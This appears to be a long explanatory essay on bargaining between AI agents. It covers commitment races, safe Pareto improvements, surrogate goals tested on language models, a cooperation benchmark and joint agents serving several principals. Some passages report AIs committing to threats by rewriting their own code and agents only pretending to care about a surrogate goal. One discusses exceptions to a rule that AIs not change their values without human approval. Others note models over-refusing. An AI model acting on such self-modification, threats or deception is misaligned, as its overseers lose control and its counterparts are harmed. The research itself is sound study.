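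An owner can defend itself by ordering its agent to sell exactly 4 units whatever happens. The other owner then gains nothing from a sales-driven agent, because the first agent will not cut its own sales in response. But this order only makes sense if the owner already knows what demand will be, and much of an agent's value is that it can adapt to conditions its owner did not foresee.

If the owners could submit any program, and each program could read the other, both could submit one that sells 3 units if the other program is the agreed one and 4 otherwise. Each owner would earn $18, and an owner that submitted something else could earn at most $16. The fall in profit to $11.52 therefore depends on limiting the owners to simple bonuses. Conditional programs could prevent it, but the owners would first have to agree on one, and buyers would pay $6 a unit.

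### Contracts that the rival cannot see

Strategic delegation normally works only if the rival knows about it. If the second agent does not know about the first agent's bonus, it still sells 4 units. The first agent then sells 5.2, the price is $2.80, and its owner earns $14.56. The owner would have earned $16 with a faithful agent, so a secret bonus leaves the owner worse off.

Katz (1991) found in *Game-Playing Agents* that contracts rivals cannot observe cannot commit an agent if everyone knows that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent. He expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. A principal might then adopt a term for an ordinary reason, such as sharing risk, that also commits the agent in its dealings with others.

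The comparison shows that code transparency can reward principals for making their agents unfaithful. In the example, each owner does best with a faithful agent when nobody can read the agents' goals, but once the goals are visible, each does best with an agent that will sell more than its owner would want at the time. A check for deception would find nothing wrong, because neither agent has lied and both sides have read the code correctly.

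### Races to commit first

Two principals may also try to bind themselves at the same time. Suppose A and B can each either lock in a demand for $60 of the $100 or wait. If only A locks in its demand, B sees it and accepts $40, because a fight would leave B with $30. If both wait, they divide the money equally. If each locks in a demand before seeing the other's, together they claim $120, so they fight. The table lists A's payoff first.

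| | B locks in $60 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A locks in $60 | 30, 30 | 60, 40 |
| A waits | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is a version of the game of Chicken. In the only equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each locks in its demand half the time. So they fight a quarter of the time, and each gets $45 on average instead of $50.

Schelling described the same danger with commitments sent by letter. If a commitment binds its author as soon as he signs it, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives, both parties can bind themselves to incompatible positions. He also noted that a party known to be unreachable has an advantage, because the other side can't deter it by committing first.

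Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI agents could face strong pressure to commit too early. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. He calls such agents both "bullies" and "cowards" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to a credible threat themselves unless doing so would invite too many further threats. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

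Each agent also has a reason to keep thinking, since understanding the situation better would lead to a better commitment. But if it thinks for longer, it may learn that the other has already committed. Kokotajlo expects this to push agents to commit sooner than is good for them collectively. In his example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are committed to war, even though neither set out to exploit the other.

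People make few threats of this kind and carry out fewer. Kokotajlo argues that this is less reassuring about AIs, which could bind themselves far more firmly than people by changing their own code, and could more easily prove that they had done so. Some AIs might also be hard to retaliate against. He was uncertain how serious the problem would be, and did not claim that disaster was the likely outcome.

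### Would conditional commitments stop the race?

A capable agent could make its demand depend on what the other side has committed to, or revise its commitment when it learns more, rather than lock in a fixed demand. According to this argument, if both agents do this sensibly, neither has to choose between committing blindly and being exploited.

Three simple programs for the $100 dispute show how far this helps. Rigid always demands $60. Yielding takes an even split if the other program will accept one, and otherwise accepts $40. Firm also takes an even split but fights over anything less. In each cell of the table, the row program's payoff comes first.

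| | Rigid | Yielding | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 30, 30 | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |
| Yielding | 40, 60 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Firm | 30, 30 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

Yielding avoids every fight, but a principal that expects to face it will submit Rigid. Firm removes this incentive, because a principal that submits Rigid against it earns only $30, and would have earned $50 by asking for an even split. So a conditional commitment can discourage excessive demands, provided the other side reads it before making its own commitment.

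Firm's threat to fight is more severe than it needs to be. A program could accept $40 from Rigid slightly less than two-thirds of the time and fight otherwise. Rigid would then earn slightly less than $50 on average, enough to make its demand unprofitable. If the other side had already committed to demanding $60, this program would still reach a deal in most cases.

The two programs still fight if a principal submits Rigid before it can see Firm, so the race becomes one to make the condition known. Two versions of Firm could also fight if their principals have different ideas of a fair share, as in Kokotajlo's example. Occasional concessions would make such fights less frequent, but each side would still have a reason to hold out for the rule it prefers.

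Revising a commitment creates another problem, because if A will lower its demand whenever B refuses, B should refuse. The agents could instead agree that no commitment binds until both have published theirs and had time to withdraw them. This would prevent either agent from being bound before it sees the other's commitment, but only if neither could bind itself secretly beforehand.

The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) shows how hard it is to be sure that a solution works. It originally argued that an agent can easily resist another agent's influence by committing before simulating that agent. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and adopted the weaker claim that the proposed method would stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. Conditional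 commitments make races less dangerous, but there is no general proof that capable agents would adopt compatible conditions in time.

### Bargaining before the programs are known

The theory of program games usually starts with two finished programs that their owners submitted simultaneously. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) adds the period in which the agents are still deciding what to commit to. The model has two agents, Alice and Bob, and a time T, when both first know which single program each has committed to.

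After T, the programs bargain. Each credibly reports its demands and what it will do if bargaining fails, such as leave the disputed resource alone or start a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If they lock in incompatible demands, each carries out the response it reported. A program can be conditional. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

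Before T, an agent can do three kinds of thing:

- **Commit to some limits on its program.** The agent does not have to choose the whole program at once. It could promise never to accept less than 50 per cent, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor that follows a known decision theory. The successor might have a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what the principal cares about.
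- **Open or close an information channel.** The channel tells the agent whether the other has made a credible commitment. It might be a server run by a third party that both trust.
- **Prepare.** The agent can think about strategy or develop better ways to make and verify commitments.

An agent can sometimes benefit from closing a channel, even when information is useful. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, hoping that she will see it and adapt. If Alice visibly closes the channel until she can commit, Bob's demand cannot influence her, so he has less reason to make it. Schelling saw this advantage in being unreachable. The risk is that Bob may close his channel too, and both may then commit without knowing what the other has done.

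DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, including a program equilibrium. An equilibrium requires each principal's expectations about the other's program to be right, and nothing guarantees this before T. As in the earlier example of clashing demands, each principal may choose the best program given its expectations and still be wrong about the other's program. By the time it learns this, it may no longer be able to change its own.

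The model also assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that neither agent has private information, and that only two agents interact, so it does not explicitly represent reputation. It leaves out the choices of the people who develop the agents. DiGiovanni does not expect weaker commitments or private information to change which measures against conflict are most promising. The model does not estimate how often bargaining would fail.

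The timing of code transparency matters. If agents can read each other's draft programs while they can still revise their own, they may discover a conflict and avoid it. Once nobody can change the programs, reading them will show the agents why they are about to fight, but they can no longer prevent it by revising their code.

### Credibility from outside the program

Principals have older ways to make promises credible, some of which do not require anyone to read an agent's code. In the engineering firms' Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract could require a firm that defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 3. The defector would then keep 2 of its 5, and the cooperator would get 3 instead of nothing. Each firm would earn 3 by cooperating, whatever the other did, and at most 2 by defecting.

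A mediator could achieve the same result. Suppose each firm can hand its decision to a mediator that has published its rule. The mediator cooperates for both firms if both use it, and defects for a firm that uses it alone. If both firms use the mediator, they get 3 each. A firm that refuses while the other uses it gets at most 1.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation. In the repetition games, the same players met again and saw each other's recent moves. In the reputation games, players changed partners every round but could see what a new partner had done before. In one version, they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.

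The researchers tested six model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, in four social dilemmas, and told each agent to maximise its own points. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which proposal to use. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common.

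| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Mediators and contracts helped most, and selection strengthened cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that all four kinds of mechanism can sustain full cooperation between rational players, if repeated encounters are likely enough to continue. The large differences in the first column therefore reflect how well these models used each mechanism. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

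Reputation worked poorly even though the models had more information about their partners. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Adding the records of earlier partners made the results slightly worse. This suggests that agents may also make poor use of the additional information that code transparency gives them about each other.

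Contracts and mediators produced good results when the experimenters enforced every payment and made every mediator follow its published rule. The agents also knew the exact payoffs, and all the models are now old. The benchmark shows that language-model agents can use a credible commitment when they have one, but outside the experiment someone has to enforce it.

A court can do this for the engineering firms and, unlike a readable program, can hold a firm responsible for what its managers do. If they move the best engineers to another client, the firm owes the payment whatever its agent's code says. But the court must be able to establish who worked on the project, and two governments may have no court that both obey. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) describes cryptographic systems that enforce commitments without a court and already coordinate trading programs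 with large sums at stake. According to the paper, it is unclear whether methods from cooperative AI research would withstand attacks by people with a strong financial motive.

Outside enforcement can support threats as well as promises. The house buyer's bet was an enforceable contract that he used to force down the price, and the seller had no say in it. The contracts in the benchmark needed every player's consent, so no player could use one to impose a demand on another.

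The benchmark did not include readable programs, so it cannot show whether they would work better than contracts or mediators. Glass proposes adding published strategies as another mechanism. He expects models to cooperate conditionally with an opponent they can read, by the same reasoning that leads them to defect against one they cannot.

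## Reducing the harm of failed bargaining

Contracts, mediators and readable programs can help two agents reach a deal, but none of them guarantees one. If A and B both lock in a demand for $60 of the $100, they fight and get $30 each. Their principals could agree in advance to make such a fight less costly. They would not have to settle how to share the $100, and the agents could keep making the same demands. Researchers call this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement, "safe" because it leaves every party at least as well off whatever their original bargaining strategies were.

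### Agents that bargain as before

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with an example in which two countries both want a desert containing oil. Each country trusts an agent to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so each does better to arm whatever the other does. The table gives the payoffs when both are armed, with the first country's payoff first.

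| | Second country demands | Second country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| First country refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country has an army, the payoffs are the same except when both demand the desert. Their leaders then confront each other without a war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

The countries can therefore tell their agents to raise no army and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3 to each side. The agents then face the same payoffs as in the table, so they should make the same choices. Where they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1. Every other outcome is unchanged.

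To define the idea exactly, let G be the original game and S the game that the principals tell their agents to play. Let Π(G) be the outcome the agents reach when they play G, and let u be the principals' true payoffs. S is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

u(Π(S)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every principal, with certainty

The principals may have no idea what Π(G) will be, so the inequality must hold whatever it turns out to be, given two assumptions about the agents. First, they never choose an action if some other action would be better whatever the other side does. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

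The principals therefore don't need to agree on a fair split. Suppose the first country expects the second to back down, and the second expects the opposite. Each then expects a payoff of 2 and would refuse to toss a coin for the desert, because the toss is worth only 1 on average. But both can accept the safe improvement, because it doesn't change the outcome either expects and helps only if the agents clash. If they clash with probability c, each country gains 4c on average. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each agent demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash in one game out of 16 and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries can make the agreement without knowing the equilibrium or the probability of a clash.

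Each country's instructions must take effect only if the other country gives the same ones. A country that disarmed unconditionally would invite an invasion. Each side must therefore be able to see the other's instructions and rely on them, which code transparency could make possible.

### Threats against something nobody values

One principal can sometimes change its own agent and leave the other side to adapt, by giving the agent a surrogate goal that draws threats away from what the principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

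*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains surrogate goals with a business dispute. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market and threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising if he stays. Bob's AI agent decides whether to give in. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers. So Bob tells his agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping her from spending it on hostile advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

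For this to work, the two threats must cost Alice the same. If she had to burn $200 to get the same effect as $100 of advertising, she would stick with advertising. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that matching the threats is hard because the two sides rarely know exactly how attractive each one is.

The agent must also be equally concerned about both threats. Suppose it gives in to the advertising threat 30 per cent of the time. If it gave in to the burning threat only 10 per cent of the time, Alice would go back to advertising. If it gave in 50 per cent of the time, she would switch to burning, but Bob would leave the market more often than before.

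If Bob's agent responds identically to threats to burn money and threats to spend it on advertising, Alice has no reason to prefer either, so she might still choose advertising. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to advertising threats. But if Alice doesn't understand surrogate goals and ignores this one, he will have changed how his agent responds to ordinary threats for no benefit. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) instead proposes making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate. The agent might treat a threat to burn $100 like a threat to spend $101 on advertising. A larger margin could compensate Alice for the risk that the agent is only pretending to care about the surrogate.

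That risk is the reason for the last condition, credibility. Alice must believe that the agent would give in to save money that is not Bob's. Bob would be better off with an agent that only appeared to care, because Alice would then make harmless threats and get nothing for them. She therefore needs some way to inspect the agent, which is difficult if it is a neural network, because neural networks are hard to interpret.

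An agent with a surrogate goal wants something its principal does not, like the sales-driven agents in the market with two sellers. Those agents took profit from the rival firm, but a surrogate goal leaves Alice's prospects unchanged, so she has no reason to resist it. She would have a reason if Bob committed his agent to refuse every threat. Bob also doesn't need to judge the strength of her position, as he would if he wanted to pay her to leave him alone.

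### Simulated conflict

Two agents could also agree to bargain as usual and, if they fail, accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the $100 dispute, the simulated war could be a coin toss, which would make a clash worth $50 to each side on average instead of $30. If they lock in demands for $60 as often as they did in the race to commit, the toss raises their average payoff from $45 to $50.

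The agents use Powell's lottery here only as a fallback, so neither side has to give up hope of getting $60. But the fallback also makes locking in a demand more attractive. Once a clash is worth $50, a side gets $50 or $60 by locking in and $40 or $50 by waiting, so both sides would always lock in. The agents must therefore commit to bargaining as if a clash were still worth only $30.

The two sides must also agree on which lottery to use. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) describes a dispute over territory in which one party accepts only a lottery that gives each side the same odds of winning as a war would, while the other insists on even odds. If neither gives way, they go to war.

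### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tries to make a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory by threatening either to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat. They then checked whether the model, once it had a surrogate goal, gave in to the burning threat as often as it had given in to the ordinary threat before.

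They tried four methods:

- Prompting explains surrogate goals to the model and asks it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to answer burning threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- Three-step scaffolding calls the model in three separate conversations. The first decides whether a scenario contains a burning threat, the second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and the third responds to the rewritten version.
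- Scaffolding with a tuned translator does the same, but with a model trained for the rewriting step.

Scaffolding uses separate conversations so that the model never sees the original threat when it decides. A model that knew the threat was only to burn money might refuse, because its user would not be harmed.

The error is the average squared difference between the two rates of giving in, so an error of 0.001 would correspond to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. The researchers also measured side effects in 1,216 other scenarios, where the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. An agent that failed this test might waste its principal's resources trying to stop unrelated people from burning money.

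| Method | Error on burning threats | Change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much the largest | Just over 5 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Smallest | About 9 points |
| Three-step scaffolding, with or without a tuned translator | Close to fine-tuning | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

This ranking held for all the models tested. Prompting also changed how the models responded to ordinary threats, while fine-tuning and scaffolding left those responses almost unchanged. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4's results. Oesterheld and colleagues favour scaffolding because it had the fewest side effects.

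The researchers used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024, and they trained only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that its scaffolding results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Current models would probably follow a plain prompt better, so the other methods' advantage over prompting may have shrunk.

The researchers also had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour before they could test anything, because some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones.

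The experiment covers only one of the conditions, equal concern. Nobody in it had to choose between the two threats or decide whether to believe that the agent cared about burned money, so it does not show that a real threatener would switch. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertising with favourable advertising of its own. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

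### Why an agent might refuse

A safe improvement leaves everyone at least as well off if all parties adopt it, but DiGiovanni identifies three reasons a party might refuse. The other side might adopt the improvement and then demand more, because a clash would now harm it less. It might instead reject the improvement and bargain harder against an agent known to have adopted it. Or the two sides might insist on different improvements.

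*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) derives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. In its example, two AI assistants must agree on a time for their principals to meet.

| | Second chooses slot 1 | Second chooses slot 2 | Second chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chooses slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
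| First chooses slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First chooses slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield. They then choose different slots and nobody meets. To limit this loss, each principal can turn its program into a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it behaves exactly as the original program would have.
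2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do together.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, each program lists the better outcomes it would accept.
4. If the lists overlap, both programs carry out an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise they keep the original one.

The principal is better off if the lists overlap and otherwise ends up where it would have been anyway, provided that no other program treats it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

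Each side must still choose which outcomes to put on its list. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting game, every efficient outcome gives each principal at least 1. The first principal can safely offer all the outcomes that give the second exactly 1 and itself between 1 and 3, using lotteries between slots 1 and 3. This offer does not reward the second principal for being stubborn, since it could have had 1 by giving in completely. The second principal can make the mirror-image offer. Slot 3 is the only outcome on both lists, so they meet then and get 1 each without having agreed on what is fair.

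DiGiovanni and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under their assumptions, every principal is willing to use such a program, and if all do, each gets at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, so none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. They also proved that, in general, no higher guarantee is possible.

The value of this guarantee depends on how bad the conflict would be. If two governments would each rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the programs prevent annihilation. In the $100 dispute, a side that concedes everything gets nothing, while a fight is worth $30, so the guarantee doesn't help. The coin toss would still help, but the two sides would have to agree on it.

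The proof assumes that both sides commit independently, that each can read and rely on the other's program, and that both know all the payoffs. It also assumes that each principal is certain the other won't punish it for taking part. DiGiovanni has since questioned this last assumption, because an agent might set its demands by a rough test, such as whether the other side uses safe improvements at all, and demand more from every agent that does. He also found that one of the paper's programs offers its fallback too freely, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional should solve this, but he had not yet proved that it does.

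### Keeping demands from rising

In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over what values to give a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share, while the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if it gets less. With renegotiation programs, they would make the same demands, but if they failed to agree, they would struggle for control without using the device. The first AI has good reason to accept this arrangement, provided the second is not demanding 80 per cent because it knows the device will stay unused.

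DiGiovanni proposes two ways to state this requirement. Both compare an agent's actual demand with the demand it would have made in other circumstances:

- Participation independence means that the agent demands the same as it would have if the other side had not taken part.
- Foreknowledge independence means that the agent demands the same as it would have if it had known, before setting its demand, that the other side would not take part.

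An agent can meet the first requirement but fail the second. Suppose A expects B to take part in a safe improvement. A clash would then do little harm, so A fixes its demand at 60 per cent of the disputed resource. It would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that B would not take part.

| Situation | A's demand |
|---|---|
| B takes part, as A expected | 60% |
| B stays out, but A expected it to take part | 60% |
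| B stays out, and A knew this in advance | 50% |

A's demand does not depend on what B actually does, so A satisfies participation independence, and B cannot get better terms by refusing to take part. But if B does stay out and demands 50 per cent, the two demands add up to 110 per cent and a real fight results. If A had never expected a safe improvement, both would have demanded 50 per cent and settled. Foreknowledge independence rules out this kind of harm. DiGiovanni considers the argument for participation independence simple, but leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

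If it is, the order of decisions matters. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about the threats it will face, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If the principal sets the demands first, it knows that any threats will target something it doesn't value.

DiGiovanni also worries that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident. A seemingly prudent rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if nobody was left to ask. He suggests an exception for this case. The exception would need careful wording, because an AI could use permission to adopt one harmless goal as a way to adopt others.

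### How often improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how common opportunities for safe Pareto improvements are in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026). They studied the original method, in which principals restrict their agents' actions and change the agents' goals, and a newer one called a token game. In a token game, the agents write down moves that mean nothing in themselves, and the principals have already committed to do something real for each combination of moves. An earlier form of the token game comes from their *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which uses commitments that each side can check afterwards.

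One example is a game of Chicken in which the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing. The second player's agent would never concede, because swerving is always better for that player. But the principals can agree to use this outcome and share the 8 through payments.

| Agents' moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
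| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For instance, if the first agent chooses to dare and the second chooses to swerve, the second player concedes and the first pays it 3. If both agents choose to dare, the principals choose at random between crashing and both swerving, with odds that give each an average payoff of −2. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, which keeps the incentives in proportion. If the principals instead made mutual daring harmless, the agents would dare more often, because the payoffs in a token game are real.

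Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games, with between three and nine actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. The table shows how many had a safe improvement and the average gain in the two players' combined payoff across all the games. The gain is calculated as if every outcome the agents might plausibly reach were equally likely.

| Method | Games with an improvement | Average gain |
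|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Original method | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game in which players can also burn money | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments between players | 46.3% | 0.151 |

Payments make by far the largest difference, but only one player gains from 71 per cent of the improvements they allow. The other player is no worse off but could refuse to sign unless it receives a share. Both players can gain in about 13 per cent of games with payments, compared with 6.4 per cent under the original method.

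Payments also bring back the problem of choosing between improvements. With payments, the players prefer different improvements in about 63 per cent of the games where both can gain, compared with only about 3 per cent under the original method. The original method offers fewer improvements, but they are much easier to agree on.

Money from an outside investor can help where payments between the players cannot. Suppose a crash in Chicken gives each player −9, and every other outcome gives them 6 in total. The players could sell an investor a security that pays 24 if both agents choose to dare. If both do, the players avoid the crash, collect their 6, pay the investor 24 and end up with −9 each, as if they had crashed. If the investor thinks that each agent independently dares one time in six, the security is worth about 0.67, which the players share whatever happens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld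 proved that this works in almost every game where the combined payoff can vary. Only the investor has to estimate the chance that both agents will dare. The investor must also be unable to influence the agents, since it would profit if both dared.

The percentages come from games with random payoffs, so they do not measure how many real disputes have a safe improvement. Wars and lawsuits leave more to save than random games do, because they reliably destroy part of what the parties are fighting over. The percentages also assume that both principals can bind themselves before their agents begin to bargain.

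## One agent serving several principals

Two agents with different principals have to bargain again whenever their principals' interests clash. The principals could instead bargain once, over the goals of a single AI system, and let it act for all of them. This joint agent would have no second agent to threaten or deceive.

### Trading and merging

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs to companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each has private information. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have more trouble getting managers and staff to act in their interest. Dai argued that AIs could merge without this added trouble. Two AIs would build a third to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, numerical measures of how much each AI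 values each outcome. They would check the new AI as they built it, then hand over all their information and assets. He thought that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

LessWrong's *value handshakes* reproduces a later example by the writer Scott Alexander. One AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, and another wants thumbtacks. Both know that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them. Instead of fighting, they replace themselves with a single AI that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Unlike two AIs that divide the territory, the merged AI can use each resource for the product it suits best and present a united front to any third party.

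### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual argument for a weighted sum comes from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Applied to a joint agent, it has four premises:

1. Each principal's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so it ranks risky options by their average utility.
2. The joint agent's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. The principals and the joint agent assign the same probabilities to outcomes.
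4. If every principal considers one option at least as good as another, so does the joint agent. If they all strictly prefer it, so does the joint agent.

The joint agent must then maximise

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where U₁ is the first principal's utility, w₁ is its weight, and no weight is negative.

A graph for two principals shows why. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the principals' average utilities. Choosing between policies by lottery gives the points in between, so the achievable points form a convex region. If no other policy helps one principal without hurting the other, the policy's point lies on the region's outer edge. A straight line can touch the region at that point without entering it, and the line's slope gives the ratio of the two weights.

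Harsanyi regarded the theorem as a new foundation for utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that the economist Amartya Sen thought it had little to do with utilitarianism. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that the utility numbers may not measure well-being. Principals can sign a contract without settling this, but they must agree on units. If one principal multiplies all its utilities by ten and keeps the same weight, it has ten times as much influence, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until the principals fix a common scale.

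The theorem also assumes that each principal can rank every pair of options, but a government whose ministries disagree may be unable to do this. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends the theorem to people who have a set of utility functions instead of one. Under the paper's unanimity condition, the group needs a weighted sum for every combination of their functions. A joint agent built this way would have no clear preference where those sums rank the options differently.

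### What the weights leave open

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. The principals could derive them from a bargaining solution such as Nash's or from their chances of winning a war, but they would first have to agree on a method.

A principal's weight is also different from its share of the result. Suppose the two AIs in Alexander's example value only the number of items produced, and each kilogram of metal makes as many paperclips as thumbtacks. A single AI that serves both, giving paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4, will make only paperclips. It would make thumbtacks only from metal that yielded more than one and a half times as many thumbtacks as paperclips. The thumbtack AI would do better if it controlled 40 per cent of the territory instead.

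Dai noticed a similar problem within two months of his first post. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he imagined two AIs, one that succeeds if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips and one that succeeds if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. If they merged into an AI that maximised the sum of their utilities, it would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. The AI with the less likely goal would therefore refuse to merge.

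The two AIs could solve this by tossing a coin and then building the joint agent with the winner's goal. This is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem. If the paperclip goal would succeed with a probability of 90 per cent and the staple goal with 80 per cent, weights of 8/17 and 9/17 make the two goals equally attractive. But an agent with those weights has no reason to toss the coin, so the principals must require the toss separately.

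### Principals with different beliefs

Dai's second example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and an attempt uses up a dollar worth 2. Separately, each would try its own combination, for an expected value of 2.7. If they merged into an AI that averaged their beliefs, it would give each combination a 45 per cent chance. An attempt would then be worth only 1.35, so the merged AI would try neither combination, and both AIs would refuse this merger.

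In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what a joint agent should do instead. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but a robot with fixed weights cannot offer it.

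Critch and Russell proved that a joint agent's policy leaves no room for a Pareto improvement only if it does two things. It must use each principal's own beliefs to judge what is good for that principal. It must also multiply each principal's weight by the probability that the principal's original beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed. With two principals, and the weights rescaled to add up to 1, the first principal's new weight is

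w₁p₁ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two principals gave to the observation. This has the same form as Bayes's rule for updating beliefs. If the principals agree on all the probabilities, the weights never change, and Harsanyi's formula follows as a special case.

Suppose two governments build a joint agent to manage a reservoir on their border. The agent initially gives the two governments equal weight. The first government puts the chance of rain this month at 90 per cent, and the second puts it at 30 per cent.

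| | First government | Second government |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 50% | 50% |
| Weight × probability of rain | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Weight if it rains | 0.45/0.60 = 75% | 0.15/0.60 = 25% |
| Weight × probability of no rain | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| Weight if it stays dry | 0.05/0.40 = 12.5% | 0.35/0.40 = 87.5% |

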